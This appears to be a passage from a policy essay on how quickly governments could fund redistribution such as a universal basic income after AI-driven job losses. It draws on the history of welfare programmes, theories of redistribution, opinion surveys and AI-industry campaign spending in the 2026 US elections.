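| German old-age and disability insurance | 1881 | June 1889 | January 1891 | Most wage earners, with old-age pensions from 70 |
| British old-age pensions | 1878 | August 1908 | January 1909 | About 40% of people over 70 |
| British National Health Service | 1942 | November 1946 | July 1948 | Everyone |
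| US Social Security pensions | 1912 | August 1935 | January 1940 | Workers in about half of all jobs |
| US Medicare | 1945 | July 1965 | July 1966 | Nearly everyone over 65 |
| US Affordable Care Act | 1989 | March 2010 | January 2014 | Uninsured share fell from about 14% to 11% in a year |
| Nixon's Family Assistance Plan | 1962 | Never passed | None | Nobody |
| Swiss basic income | 2012 | Rejected in June 2016 | None | Nobody |

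For the seven programmes that went ahead, the median wait was 20 years from proposal to law and 18 months from law to first payment. The proposal dates are debatable, because somebody had usually suggested the idea earlier, but the dates of the laws and first payments are firmer. If first payments must arrive within two years of large job losses, and starting them takes 18 months, a legislature has six months to notice the losses and pass a law.

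### Germany's insurance laws

Germany created the first national system of social insurance, in which workers and employers pay regular contributions and workers can claim benefits when they are ill, injured or old. According to P4H Network's *Health Insurance Act 1883*, the German emperor first proposed old-age insurance in a letter to parliament in 1881, at the request of his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. Bismarck hoped to win workers away from a growing socialist party. Parliament passed the health insurance law in 1883, and the socialists voted against it.

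Bismarck moved quickly by using existing organisations. Guilds, mines and some factories already ran sickness funds, and the law made membership of a fund compulsory for industrial workers. Local authorities had more than a year to set up new funds for everyone else the law covered. Even so, *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) reports that officials in Dresden expected 45,000 workers to join but had registered only 30,000 by mid-1885. About 3,000 employers there had not yet reported their workers.

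Germany's health insurance gave sick members free treatment and at least half the average local wage for up to 13 weeks. Farm workers, servants and the self-employed had no right to join. German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on Health Insurance (1885–1914)* shows membership growing from 4.3 million in 1885 to 15.6 million in 1914, or from about 9% of the population to about 23%. Even in Germany, the country with the fastest start, less than a quarter of the population were members after thirty years, although some funds also treated members' families.

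Pensions took longer. Bismarck had wanted a flat pension funded by taxes, but the 1889 law relied mainly on contributions and passed by only 20 votes. Workers normally had to contribute for 30 years and reach 70, though transitional rules let people who were already old claim from 1891.

### Thirty years for British pensions

In 1878 William Blackley, a clergyman, proposed that everyone aged 18 to 21 should pay up to £10 into a state fund, which would later provide sick pay and a pension. A parliamentary committee found that many young people, especially women, earned too little to contribute. In 1891 Charles Booth, a businessman who studied poverty in London, suggested instead that the state pay five shillings a week to everyone over 65. Rich people would return the money through their taxes. Critics said it would cost too much, as critics of a UBI say today.

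The Boer War of 1899 to 1902 made an expensive pension scheme even less likely in Britain, according to *The Old Age Pensions Act, 1908* (Thane, 2008). The Liberal Party won a landslide in 1906 but did not legislate until 1908. In a December 1906 memorandum, the Treasury admitted the appeal of pensions for everyone but concluded that "the difficulty is one of money".

The Treasury capped the cost at £7 million a year, and ministers designed the pension to fit that limit. They set the age at 70, not 65, imposed an income test and excluded people who had recently received poor relief, the harsh system of local aid for the destitute. They kept the weekly payment at five shillings, although Booth had by then calculated that a pensioner needed seven. Much of the money came from taxes on tea, sugar and cocoa that the previous government had raised for the Boer War and the Liberals kept.

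Payments began five months after the law passed, sooner than for any other programme in the table. Old people applied and collected their money at post offices, and customs officers, who already worked all over the country, checked the claims. On 1 January 1909, 490,000 people received a pension. Officials had expected 572,000 in the first year, but by March there were 650,000, and ministers had to ask Parliament for another £900,000. The number passed a million in 1911, after the government stopped excluding people on poor relief.

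### The Beveridge Report and the health service

As a young journalist, William Beveridge criticised the 1908 pensions. In December 1942 he published a government report that proposed insurance against unemployment, sickness and old age. It assumed that the state would also provide health care for everyone. An official report had already sketched a public health service in 1920.

The wartime coalition published its own plan in 1944. The Labour Party won a large majority in July 1945 and passed the National Health Service Act in November 1946. The service opened on 5 July 1948, five and a half years after Beveridge's report, and covered every resident from the first day.

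The British government had been directing many hospitals through a wartime emergency service since 1939, so taking over about 2,700 of them in England and Wales for the National Health Service was a smaller step than it would otherwise have been. Doctors were harder to win over, and in early 1948 they voted heavily against joining. Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, let senior hospital doctors keep their private patients and promised family doctors that he would not make them salaried employees. He needed these concessions even though he had a large parliamentary majority and a law already in force.

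### Social Security's five-year wait

Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party called for American social insurance in its 1912 platform. Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labor secretary, recalled that serious, widespread interest in the idea began only a couple of years before the 1929 crash, and that academics took it up before politicians did.

Franklin Roosevelt told Congress on 8 June 1934 that he would seek a social insurance law, and a committee of his cabinet delivered its recommendations on 17 January 1935. He signed the Social Security Act on 14 August, according to the chronology in *Social Security 1935-1941*. This took 14 months, but it began nearly five years after the 1929 crash, when about a fifth of American workers were unemployed.

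The board that ran Social Security started with no staff, offices or budget, and borrowed its first employees from other agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Social Security Act Creates Safety Net for Most Vulnerable*. It still issued more than 35 million cards in its first year of registering workers, with the help of the post office.

Monthly Social Security pensions started late mainly because workers had to pay in before they could draw them. Payroll taxes began in January 1937, and Congress originally planned to pay the first monthly pensions in 1942, but later moved the date up to January 1940. The 1935 law that created these pensions also gave states money for old people in poverty, who did not need to have paid in, and those grants began within about six months. Until 1951, more old people relied on that aid than on Social Security pensions.

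The 1935 Social Security pensions left out about half of all jobs. Farm and domestic workers were the largest excluded groups, and 65% of Black workers had such jobs, compared with 27% of white workers. Some historians blame Southern Democrats in Congress, who did not want federal benefits to make Black workers less dependent on low-paid jobs. DeWitt (2010) disagrees in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers from the 1935 Social Security Act*. He notes that Roosevelt's Treasury asked for the exclusion because its officials thought they could not collect payroll taxes from farms and private homes, and that about three quarters of the excluded farm and domestic workers were white.

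DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, makes a good case about who proposed the exclusion, but his evidence cannot show why members of Congress accepted it so readily. Whatever the reason, many of the excluded workers waited 15 years for coverage, until Congress extended it to them in 1950, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Social Security*. Congress also raised benefits by 77% that year, the first increase in a decade, after prices had risen by about 70% since 1940.

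### Medicare and the Affordable Care Act

President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance in November 1945. The American Medical Association campaigned against it as socialised medicine, and Congress never passed it. Truman's advisers then narrowed the idea to people over 65, who already had Social Security records and whom private insurers did not want to cover. The Senate rejected a version of this narrower plan in 1962 by 52 votes to 48.

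The 1964 election gave Democrats more than two thirds of the seats in both houses. Lyndon Johnson signed Medicare into law on 30 July 1965, and it began 11 months later with about 19 million members. The government already had names and addresses for nearly all of them, and it hired private insurers to process the bills.

The Affordable Care Act helps people under 65 to buy private insurance and expands Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor. In 1989 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed requiring everyone to have insurance. Massachusetts adopted a similar scheme in 2006. Democrats held the 60 Senate seats they needed to overcome Republican opposition when they passed the bill in the Senate on 24 December 2009. They lost the sixtieth seat in a special election less than a month later.

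The main benefits of the Affordable Care Act did not start until January 2014, nearly four years after it became law. States and the federal government needed time to build new insurance marketplaces, and lawmakers wanted to limit the law's official cost. The delay kept much of the spending out of the ten-year budget estimate. The federal website failed as soon as it opened in October 2013, and only six people enrolled through it on the first day. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that states could refuse to expand Medicaid, and about half of them refused at first.

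The reasons these American programmes took four years would not apply to a UBI, because recipients would not have to build up contributions and the government would not have to create a market. But lawmakers could still delay a UBI to make it look cheaper.

### Two guaranteed incomes that failed

In 1962, Milton Friedman proposed a "negative income tax", under which people with low incomes would receive money from the government instead of paying it. On 8 August 1969, President Richard Nixon proposed a version for families with children, the Family Assistance Plan. A family of four with no other income would have received $1,600 a year, worth about $14,000 today. The payment would have fallen by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned above $720 a year.

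The House passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, eight months after Nixon announced it. The Senate Finance Committee then blocked it. Conservatives thought it would discourage work, while welfare campaigners thought $1,600 was far too little and objected to the plan's work requirement. The House passed a revised plan in 1971, but Congress dropped it in October 1972.

Congress kept one part of the proposal, a guaranteed income for people who were old, blind or disabled. It became law in October 1972 and began paying in January 1974. Legislators were willing to guarantee an income to people they did not expect to work. If AI made it normal for healthy adults to have no job, the objection that defeated the rest of the proposal might weaken. But attitudes would have to change first, and legislators might keep expecting people to look for work long after few jobs were left.

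Swiss campaigners began collecting signatures for a basic income in April 2012, and about 77% of voters rejected the proposal on 5 June 2016. It left the amount to parliament, though its supporters suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. The government put the total cost at 208 billion francs a year, about a third of GDP. Most of that would have replaced existing benefits and wages, leaving a funding gap of about 25 billion francs. Some supporters marched through Zurich dressed as robots to argue that automation would destroy jobs.

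Switzerland paid its first old-age pensions in 1948, 30 years after strikers demanded old-age insurance. Voters agreed to the principle in 1925, heavily rejected the first law in 1931, and accepted another in 1947. Increasing the existing benefit has also taken years, even though the recipients were already receiving pensions. In March 2024 voters gave pensioners an extra monthly payment each year, and the government scheduled the first one for December 2026, 33 months later.

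### A century of growth in spending

The economic historian Peter Lindert has compiled two centuries of figures on government spending on pensions, health care, unemployment, family benefits and housing. The table shows this spending as a percentage of GDP, as given in *Social spending and the welfare state*. The total excludes education.

| Country | 1910 | 1930 | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
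| Germany | 0.6 | 5.0 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| Britain | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 16.8 | 27.2 | 26.3 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 13.2 | 19.4 |

The 1910 figure for Germany seems to omit what the sickness funds paid out of members' contributions. Including those payments would add a little under 1% of GDP, leaving the total still very small a quarter of a century after Bismarck's laws. No country spent 20% of GDP, Lindert's threshold for a welfare state, until the 1960s.

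The fastest ten-year rise in social spending that his figures reliably show is in the Netherlands, from 11.7% in 1960 to 22.5% in 1970. That increase of almost 11 points is about what a $12,000 UBI would cost the United States. To pay for a full UBI within two years, the US government would have to expand permanent social spending about five times as fast as the Netherlands did.

Lindert (2009) argues that Europe's large welfare states equalised incomes without reducing national output. If he is right, economic limits do not explain why they took so long to build. However, the slow pace may have helped limit any loss of output, because employers and taxpayers had decades to adjust to each increase.

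The money also goes mostly to groups that AI would affect least. In 2010 the United States spent 8% of GDP on health care and 6.7% on old people, but only 1.2% on help for the unemployed and other labour-market programmes, even though almost one worker in ten was unemployed in the aftermath of the financial crisis.

### Crises and preparation

For several of these programmes, people campaigned for decades before a large majority took office, often during or after a crisis, and passed the law within about a year. Coverage then spread slowly. Perkins expected this with Social Security, which she described as something to "build by degrees" (quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *What Is the Social Security Act*).

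The Depression and the Second World War seem to have brought Social Security and the NHS forward by years. Voters had seen hardship hit people who had done nothing to deserve it, and opponents of government spending had lost elections. It doesn't necessarily follow that a wave of AI layoffs would quickly produce a UBI.

Britain passed its pensions in 1908 and the United States passed Medicare in 1965 without an economic crisis. In both cases, the governing party's large majority seems to have mattered more. Governments can also cut benefits in a crisis. In 1931, the British government cut unemployment benefit by 10% because the Depression had reduced tax revenue and increased the number of claimants. A government that still relied on wage taxes when AI replaced workers would also have less revenue and more claimants.

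In 1934, during the Depression, Roosevelt's committee considered health insurance alongside pensions. Both proposals came up under the same president and Democratic majority, but Roosevelt left health insurance out because doctors opposed it so strongly that he feared losing the whole bill. Older Americans waited another thirty years for Medicare.

Social Security pensions had European models to copy and powerful supporters. Domhoff's *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act* counts leaders of General Electric and Standard Oil of New Jersey among the act's strong supporters. Medicare started quickly because Social Security had built up a list of old people over 25 years.

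Friedman combined the two explanations in 1982, writing that only a crisis produces real change and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". The programmes here mostly fit his account, though some large changes needed only an election. Having a plan ready was not enough either. Nixon's plan was well developed and had his backing and the support of the House, but no group wanted it badly enough to defend it in the Senate.

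Nine cases cannot settle the question, especially since most histories of welfare cover programmes that succeeded. But these cases suggest that a crisis can shorten the time from a finished plan to a law, perhaps to a year, and does much less to speed up designing a scheme and finding allies for it. If supporters of a UBI started that work only after the layoffs began, two years would probably not be enough.

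### Why benefits are hard to remove

In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to Roosevelt that payroll taxes had been a mistake. According to the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum*, Roosevelt agreed about the economics but said the taxes were "politics all the way through". He argued that workers who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions, so "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

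Roosevelt expected Social Security contributions to give workers a legal, moral and political right to their pensions. The legal right proved weak. Ephram Nestor paid Social Security taxes for 19 years, and the government stopped his pension after deporting him in 1956 for having once belonged to the Communist Party. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the decision and ruled that workers have no property right to future benefits.

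The political protection has been much stronger. In the early 1970s, large benefit increases and a faulty formula pushed Social Security's cost from about 3% of GDP to 5% within 12 years (Martin 2005). Congress corrected the formula in 1977 but kept the programme. In 1983 it raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but it delayed the first increase until 2000 and spread the rest over more than two decades. In 2005 George W. Bush proposed moving part of the system into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the proposal.

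Cutting a benefit hurts a known group of people, who notice at once, while each taxpayer gains only a little. The political scientist Paul Pierson made this argument in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), after finding that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had cut social spending much less than they intended. Thatcher did sharply reduce a second, earnings-related state pension, but it had started only in 1978 and few people had yet received much from it.

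Tax-funded benefits can also last. Britain's 1908 pension required no contributions, and no government abolished it. It helped pensioners and the families who would otherwise have supported them, and most people could expect to claim it one day.

Benefits that go only to the poor are easier to remove. The 1935 act that created Social Security also created cash aid for poor children, usually those whose fathers had died or left. Congress ended the right to that aid in 1996. At the time, about 68 families received cash for every 100 families with children in poverty, and by the early 2020s about 21 did. Earlier, in 1820, England and Wales spent more on poor relief than other countries did, bringing Britain's social spending to 2.7% of GDP. In 1834 Parliament restricted poor relief, whose recipients could not vote, and by 1840 social spending had fallen to 1.1% of GDP.

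How long people have been receiving a benefit also seems to affect whether it survives. The expanded child tax credit lapsed after six monthly payments, but a bill to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act failed in the Senate by one vote in July 2017, after people had used the new coverage for more than three years. Yet in 2025 Congress cut Medicaid and ordered states to require many adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by January 2027. Under that rule, a person who lost a job to AI could also lose health insurance.

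Contributions would give much weaker protection to a scheme that replaced wages. Social Security gets most of its money from payroll taxes. Its reserves are projected to run out in the early 2030s, after which it can legally pay only what comes in. Benefits would then fall by about a quarter, and by more if AI reduced wages. Young people who never found a first job would be left out, as farm workers were after 1935.

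## Who would fight for redistribution and who would block it

Replacing lost wages would cost far more than Social Security or Medicare did when they began, and most of the money would have to come from a few companies and very rich people. Everyone else would greatly outnumber them, but economists and political scientists disagree about how much political power that would give the majority.

### Theories of when governments redistribute

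Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard explained redistribution by voting alone in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In their model, everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same cash payment, and a majority chooses the rate. The voter with the middle income decides, because poorer voters want a higher rate and richer voters a lower one. In a simplified version, that voter's preferred rate is:

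t = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r + e)

Here r is the middle voter's income as a share of the average, and e measures how much average income shrinks as the tax rises. The median US household has about 70% of the average household's income. If e is 0.5, the middle voter wants a tax rate of 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 38%. If AI cut that voter's income to 20% of the average, the rate they want would rise to about 62%. On this theory, mass job losses would lead to much larger transfers through ordinary elections.

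The theory that rising inequality leads to more redistribution has a poor record. American incomes have become much more unequal since 1980, yet the top income tax rate has fallen from 70% to 37%. More widely, the countries with the largest gaps between rich and poor tend to redistribute least, a pattern Lindert calls the "Robin Hood paradox".

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones. People benefit from a law whether or not they campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A 10% token tax would cost Anthropic about $6.8 billion a year at its latest quarterly revenue. If the government shared out everything the tax raised from Anthropic and OpenAI, each American adult would get about $40. Anthropic would have good reason to hire lobbyists to oppose the tax, but few people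 would spend an evening campaigning for it.

Olson accepted that large groups can organise when members get some private benefit, such as the insurance that many trade unions once offered. But unions recruit through workplaces, so they would lose members as jobs disappeared.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the threat of revolt can lead a ruling elite to share power. The elite can promise transfers to calm unrest, but the poor know that it may stop paying once the threat passes. To make the promise believable, the elite permanently gives up some power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Britain extended the vote in the nineteenth century.

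In the simplest version of their model, the poor gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share the fighting would destroy. Suppose the elite receives 40% and a revolt would destroy half of all income. The poor have 60% now and would have 50% afterwards, so they would not revolt. If AI raised the elite's share to 80%, the poor would have 20% without a revolt and 50% after one, so the elite would have to offer them a great deal to prevent it.

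That calculation assumes that the revolt succeeds. If failure left the rebels with nothing, they would need a better than 40% chance of winning for a revolt to be worthwhile, and automated policing could make their chances much lower. In a democracy, the elite also can't offer its main concession, the vote, because people already have it. Giving people company shares might be the nearest equivalent, because shares are harder to take back than a yearly payment.

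In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, for example, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Daniel Waldenström disagrees in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), attributing much of the fall in Western wealth inequality to ordinary families buying homes and saving for retirement. Those families saved out of their wages, however, so this peaceful route would be hard to repeat without jobs.

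### When governments and employers need people less

Besides voting, people without wealth can stop working, resist paying taxes or refuse to fight for the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argue that AI would weaken all these forms of pressure.

Strikes work because employers cannot easily replace the strikers. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. They later secured limits on automated equipment. They would not have had this bargaining power if the ports had already been fully automated.

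Taxes give people influence because a government funded by its citizens' earnings gains from their education, health and cooperation. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would gain much less from these. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect AI's version to be worse, because oil runs out, which gives a country some reason to develop other industries.

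Soldiers and police can limit a government's power because they can refuse orders. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they were supposed to control, and the tsar abdicated within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government must also avoid harming the families its soldiers come from. Autonomous weapons would remove both limits, and AI surveillance could let officials stop a protest before it grew.

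Drago and Laine cite an older example of military technology changing who held power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell.

Oil wealth benefits the population far more under some autocrats than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear being overthrown.

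Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-rich government, since it could see a revolt coming and could return to repression once the danger had passed. They put more hope in democracy, citing research that found that countries with strong democratic institutions before they discovered oil mostly kept them. Norway is their main example.

The resource curse is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Later work by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross found that it did after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger to democracy depends on whether the state collects the money directly, as it would through a very large public fund.

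Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate income tax supplies about 9% of US federal revenue, so the federal government still depends heavily on people's earnings.

### Pensioners, disabled people and the unemployed

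Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already spend large sums on old, disabled and destitute people, whose labour employers do not value much. They suggest that such transfers can last because taxpayers police one another. A rich person who evades tax faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. But Trammell and Ho add that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee, since a shock could break this cooperation.

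Pensions are weak evidence that governments support people without power, because pensioners have a lot of political power. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Workers also have reasons to favor pensions, since they expect to grow old and many would otherwise have to support their parents. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans unusually active voters by giving them an income to defend and the free time to take part in politics.

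Disabled people who have never been able to work are a better test, because few voters expect to join them and they have little economic or electoral power. The US government supports them, but less generously than retirees. In 2025 the average retired worker on Social Security received about $2,000 a month, while the main federal cash benefit for disabled people with little work history paid at most $967, about a quarter below the poverty line. Recipients of the disability benefit can generally have no more than $2,000 in savings, a limit Congress has not raised since 1989.

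Governments do not simply abandon people whose work has little value, but their support may be meagre when those people lack political power. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would be closer to pensioners in number and in votes. But today's workers accept pension taxes partly because they expect to draw a pension, whereas someone who owned a large share of the robots would never expect to need a UBI. The recipients would therefore have to outvote the payers, and legislators would have to act on the result.

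### Whose preferences become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within about four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups.

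Gilens and Page found that a policy change happened about 18% of the time when only one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Interest groups also had a clear effect. After accounting for both, they found that the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

Critics think this greatly exaggerates the gap. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that the method tends to understate the influence of the middle group. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, looked only at the 185 questions on which the two groups' majorities disagreed, and found that the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%.

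Both sides agree that most proposals fail. Even changes that about four fifths of the public favoured happened only 43% of the time. That is discouraging for a UBI, because supporters would need to pass a new law, while opponents would only need to block it.

The affluent people in this research had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so many were the managers, lawyers and engineers who lose most in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. If legislators listen to such people because they are educated, organised and likely to vote, they might respond to AI job losses faster than they responded to factory closures. But if legislators listen because these people give money, they could lose their influence when they lose their salaries.

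For now, better-paid workers are more likely to expect AI to improve their jobs. In a poll by the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos, which Semafor reported in August 2026, four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected this, compared with 19% of those earning less than $50,000.

### What people want when they fear for their jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read any political message, 66% thought AI would reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

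The rest of the sample read a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. All the statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, which included basic income, minimum wages and unemployment benefits.

About 43% of all respondents said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did so when the survey gave them a link. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement cut the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have avoided the issue.

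For *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran experiments in Britain and the United States in which some people read that AI would replace workers and others read that it would create jobs. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to take part in politics about AI. Campaigners who warn of mass unemployment might therefore discourage some of the people they want to mobilise.

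Fear of automation also seems to increase support for taxing or restricting machines more than support for cash transfers. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and co-authors (2025) showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

The same tendency appears in a 2024 survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After adjusting for income, age and education, an independent researcher found that about 60% of those who thought AI would probably take their job supported robot taxes, compared with 47% of the others. The gap was smaller for basic income, at 55% to 50%. In a smaller Australian survey, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner found that people worried about displacement supported a basic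 income, taxes on technology companies, and training, but not limits on working hours.

Americans still favour job programmes over cash payments. In July 2026, the progressive polling group Data for Progress found that 74% of US voters supported taxing AI companies to fund job training, while 59% supported doing so to fund a UBI. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a UBI, although a plurality also thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. Trump voters were only somewhat more likely than others to favour private ownership.

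Time's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reported a similar preference, with 52% choosing a world of guaranteed jobs and 39% a world of guaranteed incomes. The survey covered just over 1,000 people in 60 countries, or about 17 per country, so it is weak evidence about any single country.

These preferences could change if jobs became scarce, because almost everyone surveyed today lives in an economy where jobs are still available. But they could still slow redistribution. A government that followed public opinion by starting with training and public jobs, as the Casar and Kelly bills would, might spend years on programmes that could not replace wages if employers needed few workers.

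### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 US elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, favours rapid AI development and light regulation. It had raised more than $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). An unsigned tracker of campaign filings, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

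The rival Public First network supports stricter safety rules. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate national safeguards. By late June, pro-safety groups had outspent pro-industry groups, nearly $28 million to about $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and proposed the AI Dividend. The Intercept found that $21.3 million of the networks' $50.7 million in primary spending went on supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He lost the Democratic primary in June.

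Elsewhere, most of the candidates they backed won their primaries. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported won, and Bores was the only Public First candidate to lose. Committees can build such records by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. The same article compares the strategy to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. The following summer, Congress passed a law the industry wanted.

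The general election went badly for the AI industry's groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate they had backed most heavily.

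Democrats won widely that year, so those defeats shouldn't be read as a public vote on AI. Many of the advertisements also had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

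The campaign was also mainly about regulation. Neither network made taxing AI and sharing the money its main focus, and people who might one day need a UBI had no comparable committee. The closest was Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June with support from union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

California gives a better idea of how the very rich would respond to a direct threat to their fortunes. Billionaires spent $378 million against that one state's wealth tax, more than seven times what both AI networks spent on primaries nationwide. The contest fits Olson's theory well because each opponent stood to lose at least $50 million, while most supporters could expect only a small benefit from better-funded health care.

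The new Democratic majority in Congress may be friendlier to AI taxes, but the party had no common plan when it won. When Axios asked Senator Ed Markey what Democrats would do differently on AI if they took control, he said they would hold hearings (*Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*). Any law would also need President Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

### Why rivals agreed on sharing in mid-2026

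In June 2026, people who disagree on most other issues said that the public should receive part of the wealth from AI. The table lists their positions as described in Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* and Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*.

| Who | What the public would get | Who would control it | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
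| Bernie Sanders | A fund of AI company shares | Government, with votes and board seats | Half of each company |
| Sam Altman | A fund of company shares | Not settled | 2.5% of large companies |
| Donald Trump | "Pieces" of AI companies | Not settled | No figure |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Accounts holding broad investment funds | Individuals | No figure |
| Gavin Newsom | Accounts holding shares | Individuals and families | No figure |
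| Elon Musk | Cheques from the federal government | Government | No figure |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | Health care, education, jobs and unemployment insurance | Government | Higher taxes on companies and the very rich |

Proposals for "sharing" differed widely in size. The 50% public stake Sanders proposed would pay each person about $1,020 a year at his proposed payout rate. A single transfer of 2.5% of the same companies would pay about $51 a year. In a 2021 essay, Altman suggested charging 2.5% every year, which would give the public half of each company after nearly three decades if the public sold none of its shares. Gardels reports that Altman met Sanders and told him 50% was too extreme.

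Sanders, Trump and Altman each had a reason to speak up before settling the details. Sanders wanted public control over the companies, and the money gave him a popular argument for it. Trump could promise voters a stake without asking them to accept a tax. Altman could hope to replace a 50% tax with a much smaller one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made that reasoning explicit when he urged other billionaires to support a good AI tax. Otherwise, Saunders quotes him as saying, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

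Saunders expects the fight to continue even if Congress creates a fund. Many on the left would spend the proceeds on public services such as child care and housing, while many on the right would prefer Alaska's model, which sends residents cheques without a new government programme. Any money Congress spent on services would be unavailable for cheques, a trade-off Alaska's legislators have already faced.

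Other opponents reject the whole idea. Some Republicans insist that any transfer of shares must be voluntary. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* objects that Senator Kelly's tax singles out earnings from one technology, and warns that a large tax would leave companies less to invest in research. It also mentions that American telephone companies already have to pay into a fund for rural and underserved areas, a precedent that supporters could use.

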